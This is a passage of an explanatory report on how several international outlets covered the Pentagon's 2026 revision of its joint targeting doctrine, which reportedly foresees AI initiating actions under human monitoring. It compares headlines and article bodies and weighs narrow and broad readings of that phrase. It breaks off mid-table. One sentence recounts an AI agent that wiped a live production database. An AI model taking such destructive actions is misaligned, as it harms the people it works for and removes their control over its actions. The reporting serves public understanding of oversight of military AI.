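# How the international press reported the Pentagon's 2026 doctrine on AI in targeting

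## The revised targeting doctrine and how it became known

Joint targeting doctrine is the written guidance that the United States armed forces follow to find, choose, approve, strike and assess targets when several services fight together. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. The public learned of the change on 25 June 2026, when Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that the Pentagon foresees, in the revision, systems in which artificial intelligence (AI) initiates actions while people monitor. In the following days, outlets in Russia, Italy, Benin and elsewhere retold her story. Some wrote in their headlines that the Pentagon was letting machines choose targets or carry out attacks.

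Whether such headlines are right depends a good deal on what "targeting" means. The everyday sense is aiming a weapon, but the doctrine uses the word for a longer process that is mostly staff work involving databases, lists, boards and lawyers, with weapons fired only late in the process. Software could start many of the actions in that process without being involved in firing a weapon.

### Who writes the doctrine and who follows it

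The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, dated 28 September 2018. The Joint Chiefs are the most senior officers of the US services, and their chairman directs the writing of joint doctrine. The Air Force was the lead agent for the 2018 edition, and the operations directorate of the Joint Staff, the chairman's headquarters, was its sponsor. The doctrine applies to the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run US operations around the world, joint task forces, the services and the agencies that support them in combat. It normally prevails over a service's own manual where the two conflict.

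The doctrine is more binding than advice but less binding than an order. The preface calls the guidance "authoritative" and tells commanders to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. It also leaves them free to organise their forces as they see fit.

The doctrine's daily users are "targeteers", specially trained staff who guide the targeting process, along with intelligence analysts, operations planners, military lawyers and "weaponeers", who calculate what means a target requires. The Joint Staff runs the Joint Targeting School to train them. The school's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, sets out the training students must complete to graduate.

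### The targeting cycle, phase by phase

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as anything that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. It can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. The action can be bombing, but it can also be seizing a network's money or broadcasting to its fighters. The cycle that leads from a commander's aims to such an action has six phases.

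It starts with the commander's objectives, guidance and intent. The joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, sets priorities, defines which targets will need an immediate response, states what actions are authorised and decides who else may validate targets or approve the target list.

Most of the analysis happens in the second phase, target development and prioritisation. Analysts break an enemy system, such as air defence or fuel supply, into its components, then into single targets, and then identify the element each target cannot function without. They open an electronic folder on each candidate. A validation board or similar body then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when US forces may fight. Candidates that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions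 apply. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. The commanders of the air, land and sea components nominate targets from those validated, and staff compile the nominations into a draft list in order of priority.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match weapons or other means to each target's weak points and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. Where a strike might kill or injure civilians or destroy their property, the Joint Chiefs say the decision to authorise it may not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", a rule that bears on any argument about algorithms. If the expected harm exceeds the threshold set for the theatre of war, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

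In the fourth phase, the commander's decision and force assignment, the commander approves, amends or rejects the draft target list, planners assign aircraft, munitions and sensors to the targets, and orders go out. During mission planning and force execution, units work out the details and carry out the strikes. In the last phase, combat assessment, analysts judge what the strike damaged, how well the weapon performed and whether to attack again. An initial damage report is due within one to two hours of the information arriving, and a fuller one within four to six. Staff use these findings in the next round. In practice, they may work on several phases at once.

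### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

This process suits stationary targets. For targets that move or are found too late for the planned list, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe a faster sequence, called dynamic targeting, within the fifth phase. It usually runs within the current 24 hours. The usual example is a mobile missile launcher that the commander knows exists but has not located.

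- **Find:** sensors detect something that merits a closer look.
- **Fix:** sensors establish its exact position and identity, and staff estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.
- **Track:** sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, the work goes back to "fix", and perhaps to "find".
- **Target:** staff validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians and select a means of attack. The decision to engage falls here.
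- **Engage:** the order goes to the chosen unit, which must receive and understand it, and the unit acts.
- **Assess:** observers make a first estimate of the result.

The Joint Chiefs recount a strike in Afghanistan that shows the sequence in practice. In September 2003, a US-led task force in the Sami Ghar mountains had already marked a group of fighters for attack and warned civilians by radio to avoid activity in the area. On the night of the 16th, intelligence sources detected the group outside a remote village (find). Imagery analysts assessed the likely harm to civilians (target). An AC-130, a heavily armed aircraft, then identified the group (fix) and received clearance to engage (target again). It fired and, according to the assessment, killed eight enemy fighters. That evening an unmanned aircraft spotted about 25 more fighters leaving down a valley, and the staff began planning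 further attacks. The steps overlapped and the target step occurred twice, as the doctrine allows.

The doctrine pressed for speed well before the 2026 revision. The 2018 text notes that one aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may be able to complete the whole sequence, with "much abbreviated" coordination and approval. An appendix on automation encourages commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where they can. It classes the technology as decision support, or software that helps a person decide, and says many parts of the process were already automated, though no single tool covered them all. The Joint Chiefs also warn targeteers against relying on automation for expertise. They give the example of weather data that passes between machines until it reaches a user who does not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has checked it. A strike decision could then rest on expired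 information.

### In, on and out of the loop

Bloomberg's report relied on a distinction from the debate about automation. A human is *in the loop* when a person must start or approve each action, *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

Under the definition in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition expressly includes weapons whose operator can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop can also be autonomous.

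The word "loop" is also ambiguous. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites three legal scholars, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who use it as a synonym for an algorithmic decision-making process. In that sense, a single strike can contain several loops. An officer might be on the loop while software finds and tracks a vehicle, and in the loop when approving the attack. Calling a whole doctrine "on the loop" therefore leaves unclear which step the machine starts, which a reader needs to know to tell whether AI will fire weapons.

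### From the April approval to the June headlines

The revised doctrine was approved in April 2026, though it is often misdated to June, when the news broke. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, an article for the Beninese newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune, gives the month of approval but not the day. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, does the same and adds that the Pentagon did not disclose the approval at the time. The revision had therefore been in place for roughly two to three months when Bloomberg described it on 25 June.

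Bloomberg's report included two official comments. According to the Chinese version in Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes resulted from years of comprehensive study and lessons learned. Amoussou reports much the same in French, but includes progress in AI as another reason. A Pentagon official added that the department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously.

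Judging only by the schedule for revising doctrine, the claim about years of study is plausible. Under the rules in the 2018 edition, formal assessment of a joint publication begins about two years after it appears, revision begins after three and a half, and the new text must be finished within five years of signature. A successor was therefore due by September 2023. The Joint Staff has since changed its procedures. *CJCSM 5120.01D*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on writing doctrine, introduces a 300-day revision process and a "futures chapter". A passage about systems that the forces do not yet use would fit well in such a chapter, but it is unknown whether the 2026 revision has one.

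Outlets in other countries reported the story quickly. Life.ru published *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), or "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars", at 07:40 Moscow time on 26 June. The Chinese-language service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, followed a little over two hours later, and Amoussou about three hours after that. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico also covered the story. Life.ru and Amoussou credit Bloomberg, while Sputnik credits "Western media" that cite internal Pentagon documents. None of the three shows any sign of having seen the doctrine independently, so where they agree, they repeat one newsroom's reading of it and do not corroborate one another.

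### What is known of the text

The Pentagon has not published the revision. Every phrase from it in this report comes from other outlets that quoted or paraphrased Bloomberg's account.

Wondrasek, a post of 8 September on a software company's blog, has the fullest set of English fragments from the doctrine, though it is a weak source for a military text. Besides the sentence about AI initiating actions, it quotes the aim to "increase the tempo of operations", an acknowledgement that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also mentions provisions on reducing civilian harm, which it says came a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Sputnik paraphrases another passage, on a possible future need for fully autonomous systems.

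Fragments like these lose precision in translation. The English quotation describes AI acting with "human monitoring", while Sputnik's Chinese article says human control (人类控制) and Amoussou writes of supervision by a human official. Control is stronger than monitoring, so the Chinese version is more reassuring than the English. Because the original document is not public, any argument that depends on a single word has to rely on the English fragment, which is itself quoted without its surrounding paragraph.

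Accounts also differ on how secret the document is. Amoussou calls it internal and not officially published, while Wondrasek uses "secrecy" to mean that the Pentagon has kept the text from the public. Neither reports a classification marking, and the US military can withhold a document without classifying it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes an unclassified targeting manual labelled "For Official Use Only". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), an official chart of current doctrine that lists publication 3-60, has separate categories for texts that require a military access card, controlled but unclassified texts available only on a secure network, and texts with classified appendices. The evidence shows only that the revision is unpublished. Calling it classified would be a guess, though it could have a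 classified appendix.

Earlier editions reached the public by different routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint doctrine for targeting* (2002) was openly available on a Defense Department website. In 2013, according to Popular Science, the Joint Staff released the targeting publication after Micah Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2018 edition is in the Pentagon's online reading room for documents released under that act. The 2026 revision may come out the same way, but according to Wondrasek it had not been released as of 8 September, and the 2018 edition was still the only one open to readers. No official statement confirms this.

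That leaves the 2018 text as an imperfect baseline for any comparison. It predates the April approval by seven and a half years, although the rules call for a new edition within five. The Joint Staff may have issued another edition in between without publishing it, in which case some of what looks new in 2026 could be older.

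## What each outlet wrote, in the headline and below it

The foreign outlets all drew on one Bloomberg story, but they gave their readers quite different impressions of it. Much of the difference comes from framing, the choice of what to put first, stress or leave out. Framing affects how readers interpret the facts, even when nothing in the report is false. A reporter who opens with the Pentagon's assurance of human control may be working from the same notes as one who opens with machines starting attacks.

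A news report has three layers that are useful to examine separately. The headline is a few words long, and in many newsrooms an editor writes it, not the reporter. People who scroll past the story on a phone see only the headline. The opening is the first paragraph and any standfirst, the summary line between headline and text. The body is everything after that, and usually contains the qualifications and the officials' replies. If the layers conflict, a reader's impression depends on where they stop reading.

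Bloomberg's wording gives a rough baseline for comparing the other outlets. Life.ru and Punto Informatico both link to its original story, whose web address contains the words "Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets". Such addresses usually follow the headline a story had at publication, though editors sometimes change the headline later. If this one did, Bloomberg's original headline did not mention attacks or any transfer of decisions to a machine.

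### Headlines about entrusting targets and attacks to AI

Life.ru was the first of the outlets considered here to publish, and its headline, that the Pentagon "will entrust AI with choosing targets" for strikes in future wars, went well past that baseline. The article, by Liya Muradyan, is more cautious from the start. Its opening says only that AI will have "более важную роль" ("a more important role") in choosing targets. The second paragraph says the new principles *allow* a move to systems in which AI initiates actions "под наблюдением человека" ("under human observation").

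The body of Life.ru's article does not report any decision to let AI choose targets. It comes closest where it quotes, in bold, the doctrine's statement that the speed of future combat and the progress of adversaries "may require" the use of fully autonomous systems. The statement does not specify what those systems would do, and the headline replaced its "may" with a plain future tense.

One passage in the text does give the headline some support. Muradyan contrasts systems in which AI initiates actions with the present, when "решение всегда принимает оператор" ("the operator always makes the decision"). In Sputnik's Chinese version, people initiate actions today. Once "initiate" has become "decide" for people, it is easy to read it that way for AI too, which would help explain a headline about AI choosing targets.

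The fourth paragraph contains the Pentagon official's denial about present AI tools. Muradyan then writes, outside quotation marks, that the command keeps "полный контроль над каждым решением" ("full control over every decision"). None of the other outlets uses the word "full". The article therefore has one of the two most alarming headlines and the most sweeping reassurance in its body. The denial and the headline do not strictly contradict each other, because the denial is about tools in use now and the headline is about future wars. But someone who saw only the headline would not learn that the doctrine mentions a human role.

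Three days later, on 29 June, Punto Informatico published Tiziana Foglio's "L'AI entra in guerra: il Pentagono affida agli algoritmi gli attacchi" ("AI goes to war: the Pentagon entrusts attacks to algorithms"). The headline is stronger than Life.ru's because it refers to attacks rather than the choice of targets, and because it is in the present tense.

Here the opening is as strong as the headline. According to the standfirst, the Pentagon has rewritten the rules of modern war, "dando il via libera all'AI per ingaggiare il combattimento" ("giving AI the green light to engage in combat"). The first paragraph calls this a historic and somewhat worrying step, and contrasts it with an old rule under which a soldier had to start every attack. A subheading then reads "L'AI può avviare gli attacchi" ("AI can start attacks"). Foglio comes to what Bloomberg reported only below this subheading. She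 writes of systems in which AI takes the initiative in *actions*, and describes the human role as "semplice supervisione" ("mere supervision"). The surviving English fragment has only "human monitoring", without "mere".

Foglio reports the official assurance, but in a way that invites doubt. She writes that the Pentagon "cerca di essere rassicurante" ("tries to be reassuring") when it maintains that people keep final control over life-and-death decisions. Her next sentence begins "Ma il confine diventa sempre più sfumato" ("But the boundary is becoming ever more blurred"). She leaves out the part of the denial that is more specific and easier to check, that the department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously. Her scepticism may well be justified, since officials have an interest in sounding reassuring and their assurance doesn't prove that people keep control. But readers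 need to know exactly what the official denied to judge whether the denial is credible.

Punto Informatico is the only one of these outlets to mention that the doctrine itself contains a warning. Foglio writes that the text recognises the risk of "una fiducia cieca negli algoritmi" ("blind trust in algorithms"), which is somewhat more heated than the English phrase about over-reliance without human oversight. She also mentions deep moral and legal dilemmas, but as her own observation. The English fragments attribute that admission to the doctrine, and it would have been more striking if she had presented it as the Pentagon's.

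Three of the article's eight paragraphs deal with the doctrine. The rest cover the use of AI in the war in Iran, a January 2026 strategy for military dominance through AI, a requirement to field new models within 30 days of their commercial release, and contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Palantir. The article puts a United Nations call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June under a subheading about resistance beginning to mobilise. This context is useful and tells readers something about US policy that the shorter articles do not. It also presents the revision as one episode in a contest between an aggressive administration and its opponents, so readers are less likely to take it for a routine update of staff guidance.

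### Two versions from one Russian agency

The headline from Sputnik's Chinese service was much closer to Bloomberg's. It translates as "Media: Pentagon allows AI to play a greater role in future military target selection", with "Media" attributing the claim to others. The opening is more cautious, with AI only "可能" ("may") playing a greater role. The article quotes the Pentagon official's denial in full, in its own paragraph. But its vague credit to "Western media" would not tell a Chinese reader where to check the account.

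Sputnik Türkiye ran the story that evening as *Pentagon, askeri hedef seçiminde yapay zekanın rolünü artırıyor* (2026), which means "The Pentagon is increasing AI's role in military target selection". The headline is about as mild as the Chinese one. The article names Bloomberg and gives the officials' replies a subheading, "Yetkililerden 'Kontrol bizde' vurgusu" ("Officials stress: 'We are in control'"). The quote in the subheading is a paraphrase. In the text below it, the official says that the command continues to hold control in every decision.

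The summary attached to the Turkish article describes a doctrine "yapay zekaya daha fazla yetki tanıyan" ("granting AI more authority") in identifying and striking targets, and adds that AI will later be able to start operations. Neither claim is in the headline, and the body does not mention authority over strikes. Such summaries often appear beside the headline when someone shares a link, so some readers would have seen the article's strongest wording before opening it.

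The Chinese and Turkish articles almost certainly come from a common text. Both end with a paragraph on the Maven Smart System, which the US military reportedly used with Anthropic's Claude model to select targets in Iran, and both wrongly call it a flight control or flight management platform. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, describes it as a Palantir system that aided US targeting. Two news desks are unlikely to have made this mistake separately. The differences between the articles are therefore mostly choices that editors made with the same material.

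Life.ru's article may belong to the same group. Like the Chinese article, it describes the Joint Staff spokesperson as drawing lessons from "various situations", a vague phrase for both to use, and it follows nearly the same order. However, it does not mention Maven, and both outlets could have closely translated the same English quotation.

### Human control in the opening

Amoussou, writing for La Nouvelle Tribune in Benin, used an official-sounding headline: the Pentagon "révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire et renforce la place de l'IA" ("revises its military targeting doctrine and strengthens the place of AI"). His opening paragraph adds that the change "conserve toutefois le principe d'un contrôle humain sur les décisions d'engagement" ("nonetheless keeps the principle of human control over engagement decisions"). Of the five articles, only his tells readers by the end of the first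 paragraph that people are supposed to stay in charge.

Amoussou is also the most careful about what AI might start. He writes of "certaines étapes du processus" ("certain steps of the process"), while the other articles refer to actions, operations or attacks. His phrase fits the long staff procedure that targeting doctrine describes. The English fragment does not contain this limit. Amoussou may have added it himself, or it may come from elsewhere in Bloomberg's story.

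His article is also slanted, toward reassurance. He returns to human control, supervision or authority in nearly every paragraph, and one subheading presents an official's claim as established fact, "Le Pentagone maintient le contrôle humain" ("The Pentagon maintains human control"). After quoting the denial, he continues in his own voice that military leaders still take the decisions on the use of force. He then describes Thunderforge, a project launched in March 2025 to build AI into military planning, and again assures readers that it leaves commanders the final authority over weapons. He omits the passage on fully autonomous systems, so a reader in Cotonou would not have learned from the article that the Pentagon had raised the possibility.

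### What the five articles include

| Article | Names Bloomberg | Mentions human monitoring | Carries the Pentagon's denial | Mentions fully autonomous systems | Mentions the doctrine's warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life.ru, 26 June | Yes | Yes, as "observation" | Yes, in the fourth paragraph | Yes, in bold | No |
| Sputnik (Chinese), 26 June | No, "Western media" | Yes, as "control" | Yes, quoted | Yes | No |
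| Amoussou, 26 June | Yes | Yes, as "supervision" | Yes, quoted | No | No |
| Sputnik Türkiye, 26 June | Yes | Yes, as "supervision" | Yes, under its own subheading | Yes | No |
| Punto Informatico, 29 June | Yes | Yes, as "mere supervision" | In part: human control only | No | Yes, "blind trust" |

Every article mentions some human role, so the complaint that the foreign press hid it is not true of the text below the headlines. The articles differ in how far down they mention it and in how much the writer seems to believe it.

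More troubling, the last two columns show that no article includes both the passage on fully autonomous systems and the doctrine's warnings about relying on AI. Life.ru and both Sputnik articles reported the Pentagon's idea of fully autonomous systems, the most far-reaching in the doctrine, but left out the warnings. Punto Informatico included one warning but didn't mention the idea. Oddly, the article with the most alarming headline of the five also leaves out the passage on autonomous systems, which would have best supported that headline.

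### Possible reasons for the differences

State influence does not seem to explain how harsh the headlines were. Life.ru states at the top of its page that it receives financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media, and a Russian outlet in wartime has reasons to make the US military look reckless. But Sputnik, which belongs to the state media group Rossiya Segodnya, is if anything closer to the government, and its two headlines are among the mildest. The harshest headline came from an Italian technology site with no comparable tie.

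Other Russian coverage supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 Vesti.ru, the news site of the state broadcaster VGTRK, reported on a US audit office study of military AI that covered autonomous operations and automatic target recognition. Although these subjects could have supported an alarming headline, Vesti.ru's was only that the Pentagon intends to put AI into armoured vehicles and naval drones. In August the site covered an interview with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. According to a paraphrase in the article, AI will choose the most cost-effective weapon options for the troops, but the headline used his remark about winning battles before they start. It attributed the remark to the Pentagon and changed his hope to confidence. These are different stories from different months, so they are only loosely comparable, but they show that state ownership does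 not reliably produce headlines about machines taking over.

State ties could still affect which facts an outlet selects. All three articles from outlets with Russian state backing include the passage on fully autonomous systems, and the other two don't. A shared source text would explain that equally well. All three also carry the denial in full and omit the admission that AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, which someone trying to embarrass the Pentagon would presumably have included. This looks more like outlets quickly processing one dispatch than a campaign, though an editor with a political motive could still have written Life.ru's headline.

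The habits of technology news fit Punto Informatico rather better. The site filed the article under business and AI, and it is built like a technology story, with a historic breakthrough, the companies behind it, a race against time and a resistance. It barely mentions how military staffs process targets, which is the doctrine's subject. Foglio was also writing three days after the first reports, when a plain account of the revision would have been old news and an angle was more useful. But writers covering technology don't have to use this frame. Task & Purpose, an American site about the armed forces, has a section called Tech & Tactics, and the headline of its article *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* leads with the commanders' assurance. (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) That article has its own slant, as its photo caption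 contrasts US promises with China and Russia, which it describes as having "no qualms" about replacing people with AI.

An outlet's audience may affect how it begins a story more than the subject does. A site with many soldiers among its readers has reason to begin with what commanders promise, and a consumer technology site with what AI can newly do. This is a guess based on one example of each.

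The most innocent explanation is lack of space, since a headline has room for perhaps ten words and editors tend to cut phrases like "under human monitoring". This is partly right for Life.ru, where the strong claim appears only in the headline and the body withdraws it. But a shorter headline could have been accurate. Life.ru's, which mentions strikes and future wars, runs to 59 characters, while "Пентагон расширит роль ИИ в выборе целей" ("Pentagon will expand AI's role in choosing targets") needs only 40.

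The need to keep headlines short explains even less about Punto Informatico's coverage. Its headline uses four of its eleven words for "AI goes to war", and the standfirst and subheading repeat the claim about attacks, though both had room to qualify it. This repetition suggests that Foglio, or her editor, understood the doctrine as permission for AI to start attacks. If so, the article misinterprets the doctrine, or at least interprets it boldly, whereas Life.ru's problem is mainly its headline.

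The war in Iran probably influenced several of the articles. Both Sputnik articles and the Punto Informatico article mention it. RUSI notes that much media attention had already focused on the US military's use of AI for targeting there, in a campaign that struck thousands of targets within days, and that commentators quickly compared it to Israel's use of AI in Gaza. An editor who had followed that coverage would associate "AI" and "targeting" with bombs rather than databases and draft lists.

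Five articles, two of which share a source, cannot settle any of these explanations. The outlets differ in language, country, ownership, subject and readership all at once, so any contrast between two of them has several possible causes. The sample is not random, since it omits most of the world's press and includes the two strongest headlines partly because their strength attracted notice. It therefore cannot show how common such headlines were, or how Russian or Italian media in general covered the doctrine. The articles also don't show how many people read past the first line. They do show that specific outlets printed specific claims, and that Life.ru's article did not support the claim in its headline.

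### What a misleading headline does to readers

Experiments give some reason to think that Life.ru's headline may have misled even people who read as far as the denial. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), the psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people in Australia short articles to read, changing the headlines but not the text. The misleading headlines were true but stressed a secondary point in the article at the expense of the main one.

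One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% over the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade. Some readers saw a headline about the rise and others a headline about the fall. They remembered the figures that matched their headline better than the others. But the headlines did not skew their predictions, and both groups expected burglaries to fall the following year.

Opinion articles gave a different result. In one, an expert described genetically modified food as safe and a representative of an organic food group disagreed. When the headline warned of long-term health risks, readers predicted higher public health costs from such food than the evidence in the article warranted. The expert's reassurance had not fully undone the headline's effect. Ecker and colleagues suggest this happens because a headline biases how people interpret what comes next, and because people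 find it hard to revise a first impression.

Life.ru's article looks more like the food example than the burglary one. It gives readers no pair of numbers to compare, only a vivid claim at the top and an official's word against it. If the experiment's result applies here, some people who read the denial would still have come away expecting AI to choose targets. That is uncertain, because the experiment involved neither military news nor Russian readers. Its headlines also picked out something their articles contained, while Life.ru's goes beyond its article. A mismatch that large might mislead readers more, or it might be easier for an attentive reader to notice.

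## Starting an action, choosing a target and carrying out a strike

The headlines about AI choosing targets and carrying out attacks both come from one reported phrase. In the English fragment Wondrasek quotes, the revised doctrine includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as an evolution from today's systems with a human in the loop. Sputnik's Chinese article also reports the contrast with the current rules, under which "行动由人类发起", or "it is humans who initiate actions".

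Each part of the phrase is vague. "Actions" could mean searches, requests or missile launches. "Initiates" describes how an action begins and leaves open who decides how it ends. "Monitoring" could mean watching while ready to stop the action, or only watching.

### Nominating, selecting and engaging

To *nominate* a target is to propose it for others to consider. To *select* it is to choose it for action, and to *engage* it is to carry out that action, usually with a weapon. A target can drop out after nomination or selection. A commander may remove a nominated bridge from the list, or select it and then hold the aircraft back because a bus has stopped there.

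US documents use "select" in two senses, which makes the press coverage harder to judge. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets" and matching a response to them. Selection in that sense is mostly staff work. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", where the selection happens inside the weapon. A reporter using the first sense can honestly write that AI will have a role in selecting targets whenever software helps the staff, but a reader who has the second sense in mind will picture a missile selecting its own target.

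Selecting a target and engaging it can also be split between people and machines. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could keep flying after losing the radio signal and detonate by themselves. Software could also pick one truck out of twenty for a pilot to fire at. "AI chooses targets" and "AI carries out attacks" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

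### Five things that software might start

Five steps are enough to test the phrase: searching with sensors, nominating a target, ranking it or matching it to a weapon, requesting approval, and releasing a weapon.

Software already does much of the work in the early steps. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models in Palantir's Maven Smart System find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around them on the user's screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user moves from one step to the next, selecting one of the boxed objects and then using the software to compare the aircraft or other weapons nearby, for instance by how soon each could strike.

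On a narrow reading of the phrase, AI could start the first four steps without waiting for a user, but only a person could start the fifth. On a broad reading, AI could start all five while a person watches.

An invented case shows the difference. A US drone is circling at night over a valley where intelligence analysts expect to find a mobile missile launcher. Its camera passes over a long truck under netting.

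| Step | In the launcher case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor search | The drone turns back and a second sensor examines the truck | AI starts it | AI starts it |
| Target nomination | The truck enters the system as a suspected launcher | AI starts it | AI starts it |
| Ranking or weapon match | The launcher goes above two other targets, with an aircraft six minutes away as the proposed means | AI starts it | AI starts it |
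| Request for approval | An alert reaches the duty officer | AI starts it, then **a person decides** | AI may send only a notice, and **a person can object** |
| Weapon release | The aircraft fires | A person orders it | AI starts it unless a person stops it |

On the narrow reading, the alert prompts a review by people. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) lists what the 2018 doctrine requires before a commander approves a strike: positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. The duty officer and a lawyer go through these steps, the commander decides whether to strike, and the aircrew fires if the commander orders it. If nobody responds to the alert, there is no strike and the launcher drives away.

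On the broad reading, the system sends the order to the aircraft and shows the officer that it has done so. A commander has already decided to switch the system on and set the area, the hours and the kinds of target. The officer can still stop the strike if there is time, but the aircraft fires if nobody responds.

What happens when the person does nothing is probably the quickest way to tell the two arrangements apart. The reported phrase doesn't say.

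Now suppose the truck is a fuel tanker. Such a mistake is plausible. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. It adds that nobody outside the programme knows whether that gap has since closed. On the narrow reading, the mistake wastes the officer's time, or leads to a strike if the checks are careless, whereas on the broad reading it kills the driver unless somebody notices.

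A less visible danger of the narrow reading is that the software could mistake a launcher for a tanker and raise no alert, leaving the officer nothing to approve or refuse. Whoever or whatever controls the nominations has considerable influence over the war, even if a person approves every strike. Task & Purpose quotes a military distinction between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain", but software that filters the trucks an officer is alerted to does not fit neatly into either category.

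Suppose the commander had already approved attacks on the three launchers of one particular battery, and the truck is one of them. If AI then starts the attack, it is acting on a choice that a person made. US policy allows for this. Just Security explains that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it can engage only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow such a group must be.

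### Evidence for the narrow reading

The Pentagon already describes one system in terms that fit the narrow reading. The press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, issued under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, announces a set of AI agents, or programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Nobody has to ask for each search, so the agents initiate actions in an ordinary sense. But according to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

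The official who spoke to Bloomberg used almost the same words about the department's AI tools. This may be stock language that the press office attaches to any AI project. The official denied only that the tools select targets or carry out strikes. That denial could be true of software that routinely starts searches, nominations and requests.

A press release is an advertisement and doesn't show how the agents behave. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* adds doubts from outside the project. A Pentagon intelligence security official thought it would be nearly impossible to govern all the agents that defence offices are now building. An agent can also do harm by starting an action well before anyone fires a weapon. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, mentioned a firm whose agent had wiped a live production database.

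"Action" also has a loose sense in writing about military AI. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) uses "agentic warfare" for the use of AI agents "to take action", and predicts that armed forces will adopt them for work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. An action in this sense might be ordering a spare part or carrying out a cyberattack on an enemy.

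### Evidence for the broad reading

The contrast with a human in the loop suggests the opposite. According to Just Security, a human on the loop corresponds most closely to what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the official definition, which counts these among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. If the revision's contrast comes from the debate about weapons, it may well have been written with weapons in mind.

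The borrowed terms are used loosely, though. Just Security reports that the defence company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", while Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement. By the usual definitions, an operator who makes that decision is in the loop.

The 2018 text gives the broad reading some further support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff often use "action" for something forces do to a target, as in the commander's guidance on "authorized actions against targets". But they also title a chart "Find Step Determinations and Actions", and the find step comes long before any attack. They define a target as something considered for "engagement or action", which suggests that action is the wider term. The 2018 usage alone therefore doesn't establish whether "action" in the revision means firing.

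A better argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one, in which "initiates actions" covers only nominating and ranking targets, would mean that an existing practice was presented as a change still to come. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That campaign was under way by early March, before the Pentagon approved the revision.

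The narrow reading has a reasonable defence against this argument. In the Maven demonstrations, a user has to select the boxed object before the comparison of weapons begins. An agent that went from detection to nomination, weapon match and request without anyone clicking would be new, even if it could not fire. Doctrine also tends to record what forces have already begun to do. But the argument does weaken the most reassuring version of the narrow reading, in which the revision only lets software make suggestions, because software clearly did that before.

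The public evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. Under both, AI starts some steps of targeting while people watch, but only the broad reading includes releasing a weapon among those steps. A cautious reporter could therefore have written that AI will start steps in the targeting process, which would have been correct under either reading.

### The phrase in five versions

| Source | What AI does | What people do | The rule until now |
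|---|---|---|---|
| Wondrasek (English) | "initiates actions" | "human monitoring" | "human in the loop" |
| Life.ru (Russian) | itself initiates actions | observe | the operator always makes the decision |
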